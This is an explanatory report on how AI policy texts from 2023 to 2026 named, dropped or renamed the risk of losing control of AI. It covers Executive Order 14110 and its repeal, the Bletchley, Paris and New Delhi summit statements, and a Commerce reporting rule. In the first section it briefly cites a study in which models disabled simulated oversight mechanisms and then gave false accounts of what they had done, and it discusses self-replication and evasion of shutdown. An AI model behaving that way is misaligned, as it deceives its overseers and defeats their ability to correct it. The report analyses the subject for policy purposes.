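# How AI policy dropped, renamed or kept the risk of losing control of AI, 2025 to 2026

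## What "loss of control" meant in official texts by the end of 2024

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Computer scientists have worried about this since their field began; Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Governments took it up much later, and between October 2023 and the end of 2024 it appeared in two international summit statements, a US presidential order, the European Union's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

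In 2025 governments began to differer over the wording on loss of control of AI. President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January, the governments that met in Paris in February left the risk out of their summit statement, and the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. But California, New York, Illinois and the EU kept the risk in binding rules or wrote it into new ones.

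Few official texts contain the phrase "loss of control". Others refer to "issues of control" or to models that "evade human oversight". A search for the exact phrase would miss most of the relevant passages, so this report uses "loss-of-control wording" to mean any passage in a law or policy text that refers to the risk, whatever the phrasing.

### What the phrase means

The fullest official definitions are in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments asked for after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, so it gives a fair picture of expert opinion at the end of 2024. The report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in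 unwanted ways. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last part of the definition to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose engineers could stop a runaway system only by switching off a country's data centres for a week. The 2025 definition would exclude this case because they would have a clear way to regain control, but the 2026 definition would include it because doing so would be extremely costly. Both definitions are stricter than the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which does not require that the loss be hard to reverse.

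The 2025 edition describes a passive and an active form. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking them because the systems are too fast or too opaque, because people trust them, or because a competitor has already handed over its decisions. In active loss of control, the system works against oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Most research, along with the more specific official texts, concerns the active form.

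Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for active loss of control. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans, deceiving its monitors or copying itself to other machines. It needs a propensity to use them harmfully. People must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run code and make payments.

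The propensity to resist control could come from training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had produced a goal that nobody intended. A much more capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to avoid correction, because most goals are easier to reach when nobody can interrupt. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once somebody has switched it off. There are mathematical results behind this argument, but some of the main ones assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which the report notes is false.

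Experts have never agreed on how likely loss of control is. In May 2024 the review's interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), recorded broad agreement that the systems known at the time posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were too limited. In February 2026, before that summer's agent incidents, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. In one laboratory study they cite, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

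*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 such studies for quality and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Its main criticism was that artificial test settings may not predict behaviour in real use, and its sample includes no systems from after mid-2025. Three of the paper's six authors, including the first, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the cautious grade is hard to attribute to hostility towards the idea. Those who drafted the official texts of 2023 and 2024 had even less evidence and were writing about a harm they foresaw but nobody had yet recorded.

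The official texts also had no settled definition of "loss of control". A legal duty needs one, since a company has to know which events to report. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared the definitions in circulation and found no consensus. Definitions from other industries were little help, since the phrase can describe an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath in aviation and the loss of a licensed radioactive source in the nuclear field. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", for events that people can contain fairly easily; "bounded", for great damage that people can contain with difficulty; and "strict", for permanent outcomes such as human extinction.

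Some definitions of loss of control are very broad. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that counts any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most writers on the subject never establish what control is, though the 2025 Safety Report is a partial exception, with its one-line definition. They propose that control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose some of it to AI systems far short of superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. This may well be right about control in general, but it would be a poor test for deciding which incidents to report.

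### How it differs from misuse and malfunction

Misuse risk is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad end. If somebody asks a model for help with a biological weapon and the model gives it, the model is still under its user's control. An ordinary malfunction involves no bad intent. Bengio and colleagues list chatbots that cited non-existent precedents in legal briefs or told airline passengers about non-existent discounts for the bereaved. Such errors cost people money and sometimes do worse, but a lawyer can check the citation and the developer can correct or withdraw the model.

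In a loss of control, the harm starts with the system's own behaviour, as in a malfunction, but the people responsible cannot reliably change or stop that behaviour. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify loss of control under malfunctions but cover it in a separate chapter from reliability problems.

Loss of control overlaps with misuse. A person could deliberately instruct a capable system to resist all later interference, which would be both. The same abilities can also contribute to both risks. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and autonomous replication matter to misuse as well, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts offensive cyber skills among the capabilities that could undermine control. A government can therefore stop mentioning loss of control and still fund tests that are relevant to it.

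Severity does not distinguish loss of control from other AI risks either. Misuse could cause a catastrophe even if every AI system stayed under control, and a loss of control could do limited damage. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The term "systemic risk" causes particular confusion because the Safety Reports and the EU AI Act use it differently. In the Safety Reports, systemic risks are broad effects on society, such as job losses, and do not include loss of control. The EU AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm from loss of control.

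### The texts and their legal force

The texts that used the wording differed greatly in legal force. A summit statement is a political declaration that no court can enforce. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Six months later, in South Korea, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a further statement, which the Australian government reprinted with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

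An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can impose duties on companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Any later president can cancel it. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* in October 2023. Another order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

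A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies directly and impose fines. It stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and federal law can also displace a US state's statute. A bill that a governor vetoes has no force unless the legislature overrides the veto.

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is a law that applies in every member state without national legislation. Its numbered articles set out the duties. The recitals before the articles give the reasons for them, and courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. A code of practice is voluntary, but under the AI Act a company that follows one can use it to show that it complies with the binding articles.

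By December 2024 five official texts carried loss-of-control wording:

| Text | Date | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | Binding on agencies; revocable by any later president |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | None |
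| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | A model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | None |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | June 2024 | The Bletchley phrase again, with a mention of models that copy themselves | Guides the reading of binding articles |
| California bill SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties or heavy damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight | None after the veto |

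These passages differ slightly in what they describe. The executive order's wording concerns what a model can do, and leaves open whether the model or a person using it does the evading. The ministers in Seoul also covered propensity, or what a model tends to do, and gave the example of replication "without explicit human approval or permission".

The Bletchley phrase ties control to alignment (a system pursuing the goals its developers intend). Uuk and colleagues point out that an aligned system stays controllable, but that strong enough safeguards might also control a misaligned one. A government that reads the phrase narrowly could fund alignment research and neglect the safeguards.

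### Name, definition and duty

Drafters can name a risk, define it, or attach a duty to it, and each of these can change without the others. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration named the risk but did not define it or attach a duty to it. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The declaration is still on the British government's website with that wording intact.

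A policy can also drop the name of a risk and keep the duties attached to it, and Executive Order 14110 shows how this might happen. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gave three examples of dangerous capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Section 4.2 provided for companies that developed such models to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests. If the example about human control had been removed, a model with strong cyber skills would still have met the definition and its developer would have had to make the same reports, although officials might have looked less closely for signs of deception in them.

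For this reason the fate of the words and the fate of the duty need separate answers in every later case. Four outcomes cover the words:

- Deleted: the passage goes and nothing takes its place. The repeal of a whole instrument counts. So does silence in the next document of a series, since governments do not go back and amend an old summit statement; they leave the subject out of the new one.
- Replaced by another term: new words stand where the old ones stood, and a reader could apply them without ever thinking of loss of control. "Security risks" would be an example. A change from "issues of control" to "evade human oversight" would not, because the risk is still there under either phrase.
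- Moved to a document with less force: the wording survives, but in a text that binds fewer people or nobody. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, copied the definition from Biden's order, human control included, into a report on openly released models. A copy of that kind can outlast the order, but it obliges no company to do anything.
- Kept: the risk is still named in a text of the same force, even if the drafters have changed the phrase.

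## How the US federal wording was repealed in January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. Three days later he signed a second order requiring agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the risk that people might lose control of an AI system.

### The two orders

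Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked the AI order in one item of a list that makes up most of the document. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the number of revoked orders and memoranda at 78. The AI order is listed between one on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank.

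In the opening section, Trump accused the Biden administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", citing diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation. He gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order. He also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under all the listed orders and to undo it where appropriate.

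Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), deals only with AI. In it, Trump justified the change by saying that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

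That policy became the test for everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The president's advisers for science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security had to look for any action that conflicted with the policy or might hinder it. The agency concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose doing so. If that took time, officials were to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime. The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Officials who wanted to keep a safety programme could still have defended it, but they would have had to argue that it served national security, which the new policy includes.

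Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 did not repeal Executive Order 14110, though it is easy to think it did. It has a sentence about revoking AI policies, but its working sections revoke nothing and refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. Trump himself blurred the distinction between Executive Order 14179 and the earlier repeal in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which is mainly about state AI laws. He wrote that under the order of 23 January he had ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This is a blunter reason than he gave at the time, but it is also about the burden on companies. He did not argue in any of these orders that loss of control was unlikely or that the government should not look for it.

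### What lapsed with Biden's order

The repeal of Executive Order 14110 ended its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which included, as one of three examples, a model that could evade human control through deception. The definition covered models even if the developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, that this was because anyone with a few hundred dollars could often train the safeguards away. CNAS also described all three examples as potential national security risks, so at least some readers in 2023 already saw evasion of human control as a security matter.

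The other was the reporting duty in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department had to require developers to report on their training plans, on who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

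The order covered the risk of losing control in both the definition and this list, which includes self-replication, one way for a system to escape control. Trump's repeal removed both passages.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

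### What survived

Programs with a legal basis other than Biden's order stayed in place, at least at first. David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviewed the effects within days of the second order in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. He explained that the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) continued because the Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers. People associated the institute with Biden's order mainly because the department announced it a day after the order. Finished work, such as a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, was already public and would probably survive too.

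Other work was less secure. The White House budget office had issued two memos on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, including restrictions on systems that affect people's rights or safety. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise the memos rather than cancelling them. A scheme to give researchers access to computing power could continue its existing projects, but Robusto doubted it would take on new ones.

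The repeal also left a national emergency in place. Biden's AI order had added to a 2015 order on malicious cyber activity and, on that basis, called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the AI order had been repealed but that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect". A president could have used that emergency as a starting point for reviving the cloud rules.

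Regulations with their own legal basis needed a separate repeal. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls from Biden's last days in office. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the rule, it published a statement rejecting Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies".

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

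Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require the reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. On 26 January, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major developers and providers of computing power had replied by September 2024.

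That month the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Any company carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. For example, a developer planning to start such a run in September would have had to email the bureau by 15 April. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. After its last notification, a company would have had to keep confirming for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

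The proposed rule repeated the relevant part of the order's definition word for word, including "evasion of human control or oversight". But the bureau hardly mentioned that risk when explaining why it needed the reports. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau therefore argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models and needed them to be reliable and secure. It mentioned self-replication once, in a passage about foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use dangerous models. In its press statement, the bureau similarly promised systems that were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and had "limited risk of misuse".

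Even before Trump took office, the officials who were to enforce the duty were explaining it in terms of reliability and misuse. They may have believed that this was the main point, and the law they were using may also have left them little choice. The questions they planned to send would still have had to cover red-team results and anything else bearing on a model's safety, categories broad enough to include evidence about loss of control.

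The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without a final rule. Robusto pointed out that Trump's general freeze on new regulations then stopped the rule. The bureau did not withdraw it straight away. In September 2025, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) listed the bureau's planned rules, with the reporting rule still at the "final rule" stage. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, because agencies often carry old entries forward, and the bureau would first have had to redraft the proposed text, which cites the revoked order as part of its authority.

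### Was the duty worth keeping?

The case against the duty was partly legal. Robusto reports that some Republicans in Congress called it a flawed use of the Defense Production Act. The objection is understandable, because the Act expressly allows "industry studies" of what American companies can supply, and a study normally ends. The government wanted quarterly reports, indefinitely, on commercial products that in many cases had no military customer. The law firm Skadden made a similar distinction in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), which said the bureau could already survey an industry and the proposed rule would add continuing reports.

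The bureau's answer was that the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and defines national defence to include homeland security. That wording seems broad enough for a one-off survey, but it is much less certain that it would also support a permanent duty to hand over safety test results. The rule never became final, so no company had reason to challenge it in court.

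The complaint about burden is weaker, at least for this part of the order. The bureau estimated that the rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, and it expected to cover at most 15 companies, all of them large. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Agencies have an interest in underestimating the burden of their own rules, so the true figure could well have been several times higher, but even that would be small for a company that can afford a training run of this size. Confidentiality was a more serious concern. The reports would have described unreleased models and plans for the next six months, and the bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

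Supporters of the duty thought the government needed to know what companies were building before they released it. Some wanted the rule to go further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that employees and outside parties also have a way to report. This would have addressed a weakness in the scheme, which relied on companies to describe their own problems.

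After the repeal, critics worried mostly about risks other than AI evading human control, and the loss of that wording attracted little attention. In February 2025, for an article about the harm the repeal might do, the news site Context interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a research institute at Cambridge that studies dangers from new technology. He feared that leading American companies would stop developing their own safety frameworks, and that criminals or hostile states would exploit the gaps. The article's summary of Biden's order listed chemical, biological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks but left out evasion of human control.

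Biden's order was in force for a little under 15 months. In that time, the bureau's work on the duty consisted of one survey, which the Indian news site ThePrint described as a pilot, and one proposed rule. If the quarterly system had started straight after the survey, four rounds of reports would have been due before the repeal. The survey answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained anything about deception or self-replication.

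The companies' reports may not have contained much. In September 2024 the bureau put the number of companies above the reporting thresholds at "between zero and 15", and noted that the threshold for models was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". With hardly any model large enough to be covered, the duty to report test results would have had little effect. Officials could still have learned about companies' plans from the survey, and the bureau expected more companies to exceed the thresholds within a few years.

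Robusto judged the immediate impact of the repeal to be "limited", and he had no reason to play down the damage, because his group had campaigned for the AI Safety Institute. The evidence supports him on the first few months. The government mainly gave up future information, from a system that would have started to matter as training runs grew. It also gave up the power to compel developers. The institute could still test models, but only with the developers' agreement. Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which offered developers a voluntary arrangement.

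Compulsory reporting was still possible after the repeal. Trump left in place the Defense Production Act and the older order that delegates the president's powers under it to the Commerce Department. The bureau could have sent out a second survey the following week, but it no longer had an instruction to do so, and the new president regarded such demands as barriers.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

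Executive Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving AI dominance. They published it in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read it as a fuller statement of the January policy. *Winning the Race* described AI as a race for "global dominance", mainly against China, and aimed to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" that held companies back. In Klare's view, the White House believed at the time that leaving commercial developers alone was the best way to win.

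This shows the plan's approach to regulation but doesn't establish how seriously its writers took loss of control, because a government can oppose new duties on companies and still pay for research on keeping AI systems under control. The plan also could not have replaced what Trump had repealed, because it set policy for the government's own departments and did not legally bind companies.

### Deleted, along with the duty

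This repeal counts as deletion, one of the four possible outcomes for loss-of-control wording. Trump revoked Biden's whole order and did not replace the definition. The reporting duty ended the same day. Copies of the wording survived in NTIA's report on open models and in the unfinished Commerce rule, but officials had written both while the order was in force, so the repeal did not move the wording there.

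Trump and his staff wanted to repeal Biden's order as a whole, and doing so removed the passage on human control, which was one clause in a definition. Nothing in the two January orders suggests that they objected to that passage or had noticed it.

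## How the risk left the summit statements, from Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In their joint statement of 11 February 2025, they called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" but did not mention loss of control. The declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, does not mention it either, and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

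| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, not counting the EU and other bodies | 28 | 27 | 57 | 90 |
| Did the US and UK join? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| AI risks named | Misuse and loss of control, among others | Severe risks from frontier models, among others | Risks to information integrity | None |
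| Work promised on risk | Risk-based policies | Thresholds for severe risk | Information integrity and transparency | None |

### The Paris statement

The French presidency published the final text during the Paris summit as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its six numbered paragraphs use the word "risk" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which broadly means false or manipulated content. They do not mention catastrophic harm, shutting down a system or evading human oversight.

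The governments that signed the Paris statement commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and they "note" the voluntary commitments made there. "Note" is a weak verb in diplomatic drafting. In the statement's previous paragraph, the same governments "reaffirmed" their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance. They also list "questions of safety" among subjects for global reflection, along with linguistic diversity and consumer protection. A reader could take this to include loss of control, but nothing in the text suggests it.

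The signatories were more specific on other subjects. They welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, supported a network of observatories on jobs, and announced a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries.

The Paris statement also dropped a plan from Seoul, where governments had agreed to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. *Leaked*, the article in which the AI news site Transformer published a draft of the Paris statement, pointed out that the draft left out the thresholds and gave no new date for them. The plan was not binding, but it was the most practical step the earlier summits had asked governments to take on this subject, and the ministers in Seoul had included the ability to evade human oversight among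 the capabilities that mattered.

The drafters had time to put the subject back. The paragraph on safety is the same in the leaked draft of 30 January, the version of 7 February that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated under the same title, and the final text. Over the same period, the drafters replaced a sentence on international governance and then restored the old one, so the text was still open to changes in the final days.

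The Paris statement therefore counts as a deletion, since the drafters put no new term in place of "issues of control".

### How governments write a summit statement

The summit's host chooses the topics, officials from the invited governments comment on drafts of the statement, and each government then decides whether to sign it. All three steps made it easier to include energy, jobs and access to AI than extreme risk.

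France planned a broader summit than the previous two. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the five topics as AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Extreme risk fitted most naturally under trust, which also had to cover transparency and information integrity. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, the summit's chief organiser, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed there was "no evidence" for them.

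The wider membership probably also helped move the statements away from the risk of losing control. Few of the countries that joined after Bletchley have a company that trains frontier models, but all of them have reason to care about jobs, electricity costs and affordable technology. Concern about access came up again in late 2026, when the UN and Barbados planned a summit specifically about AI safety. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that the organisers set aside one roundtable for access, inclusion and linguistic diversity because developing countries feared missing out on the benefits of AI.

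The drafters then have to find wording that everyone will accept, because the host wants as many signatures as possible and any government can refuse to sign. They tend to cut whatever a participant strongly opposes and add subjects that nobody minds. For example, an observatory on energy use is easy to accept, but governments may resist a threshold for severe risk because it could one day oblige them to stop one of their own companies.

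EU member states had little time to comment on the text. The European Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. It submitted what it called the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. According to the Council's note, the drafters revised the text in response to the comments. The note doesn't describe the comments, so it is unclear whether any member state asked for a passage on extreme risk.

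The host's agenda seems to explain the Paris statement's omission of the risk better than wide membership and the need for consensus do. Britain had put safety in the title of its summit, whereas France had not. Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because the governments at Bletchley, including China's, also needed a text that all could accept, and they named the risk. Pressure from Trump's new administration is a less likely cause. The drafters kept the language on diversity and inclusion that led Transformer to predict that the United States would refuse to sign, which suggests that they were not writing to please Washington.

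### Vice President Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on its second day, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he was there to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He later said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

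His main argument against safety rules was that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

That suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. But it doesn't fit the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which Trump's return had just halted, because that rule would have covered only large companies. The argument is also irrelevant to how likely loss of control is, since a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger.

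Vance did speak about the dangers of misuse. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to protect American technology from "theft and misuse". Someone worried only about these dangers would want secure models and strict export controls, but would have no particular reason to test whether a model resists being shut down.

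### Why the US and the UK refused to sign

The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, noted that the American government gave no official reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Both objections would be consistent with Vance's speech, but neither concerns extreme risk.

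A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reports that Downing Street denied following the Americans and that Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word when answering a question in the House of Lords.

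Britain's objection to the Paris statement does not appear to have been that it was too weak on extreme risk. Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross mentioned loss of control or frontier models, although Britain had started the summits and some analysts regarded evasion of human control as a matter of national security. Three days after the summit, the British government took the word "safety" out of the name of its own AI institute. It had also accepted at earlier summits that the statements would cover only civil uses of AI, a limit that a footnote to the Paris text repeats, so the statements never had much room for national security.

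The strongest evidence against that reading came a year later, when Britain signed the New Delhi declaration. That text is no clearer on global governance and does not discuss national security, so if those were the government's reasons for refusing in Paris, it should have refused again. One difference is that the United States also signed in New Delhi, but two summits are too few to show that Britain was following its lead.

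People outside government disagreed over the refusal. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision, hoping it would leave room to work closely with American partners, and raised the industry's growing need for energy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

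### What safety researchers said about the statement

Transformer interviewed researchers and campaigners about the leaked draft before either country refused to sign, but their criticism applies equally to the final text because the safety paragraph did not change. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it about technical research or government testing. He thought that signing it would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that Britain should consider refusing if the Americans did. An unnamed expert wanted governments to at least declare that they would prepare for AI systems as capable as people within a few years.

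Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, was less negative. He welcomed the energy observatory and the public-interest platform but wanted stronger international efforts on "systemic risks and group-based harms".

Dropping the Bletchley wording had no legal effect, because the wording had not obliged anyone to do anything. But governments use summits to say publicly which problems they accept as theirs, and campaigners and members of parliament can later hold them to what they said. France named the risk in 2023, and naming it again in 2025 would have made it harder for France to dismiss.

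Critics who saw a wider turn away from safety also had good evidence. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), by the digital policy research group DFRLab, quoted President Emmanuel Macron promising that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". But Macron also told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, according to the BBC. He and Vance disagreed about how much to regulate, and their disagreement had little to do with extreme risk.

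### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, covered loss of control in detail in its January 2025 and February 2026 editions. Each edition came out shortly before a summit, and the drafters could have taken from it a definition of the risk, a summary of the evidence and a fair account of how far experts disagree, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report.

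When loss of control dropped out of the summit statements and remained only in the report, it lost the governments' endorsement. Governments themselves had called it a risk in the Bletchley Declaration, whereas the report gives the view of scientists, whose work a government can praise without taking a position on the risk. The change had no legal effect, because the summit statements are not binding and no government has to act on the report's findings, answer them or agree with them.

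Legislators and regulators can still borrow the report's definition, and testers can look for the three conditions it sets out (capability, propensity and opportunity). But using the report is voluntary, and the summit statements did not encourage it.

### The New Delhi declaration

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in February 2026. This was the first summit in the series to take place in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Shortly afterwards, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that 89 countries and the EU had endorsed the summit's declaration. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development,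 a UN agency. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran are on it.

The wording on loss of control did not come back. Six of the declaration's seven themes are about spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Under the seventh, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories say that a better understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, and they recognise the value of technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". They don't explain what the security aspects are, so the passage could be read as referring to the theft of model weights or to the loss of control over AI systems.

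The New Delhi drafters also changed the standard description of good AI from "safe, secure and trustworthy", the wording used in Paris, to "secure, trustworthy and robust". The Paris drafters had already deleted the passage on control, and the New Delhi drafters now dropped the broader word "safe" as well.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU member states received on 10 February, contains the same security passage. The summit adopted the text nine days later, so the passage was not a last-minute compromise.

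The New Delhi statement also suited Washington better. It omits "inclusive", "diversity" and "human rights", which all appear in the Paris statement. Its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The Trusted AI Commons, one of the voluntary projects, is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Somebody could add a test of whether a model allows itself to be shut down, but no government or company would have to run it.

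The United States refused the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration, which had even less on extreme risk and left out the parts of the Paris text that the US government reportedly disliked. This shows that the American refusal in Paris was not a demand for stronger language on extreme risk.

### Geneva in 2027, and a separate summit on safety

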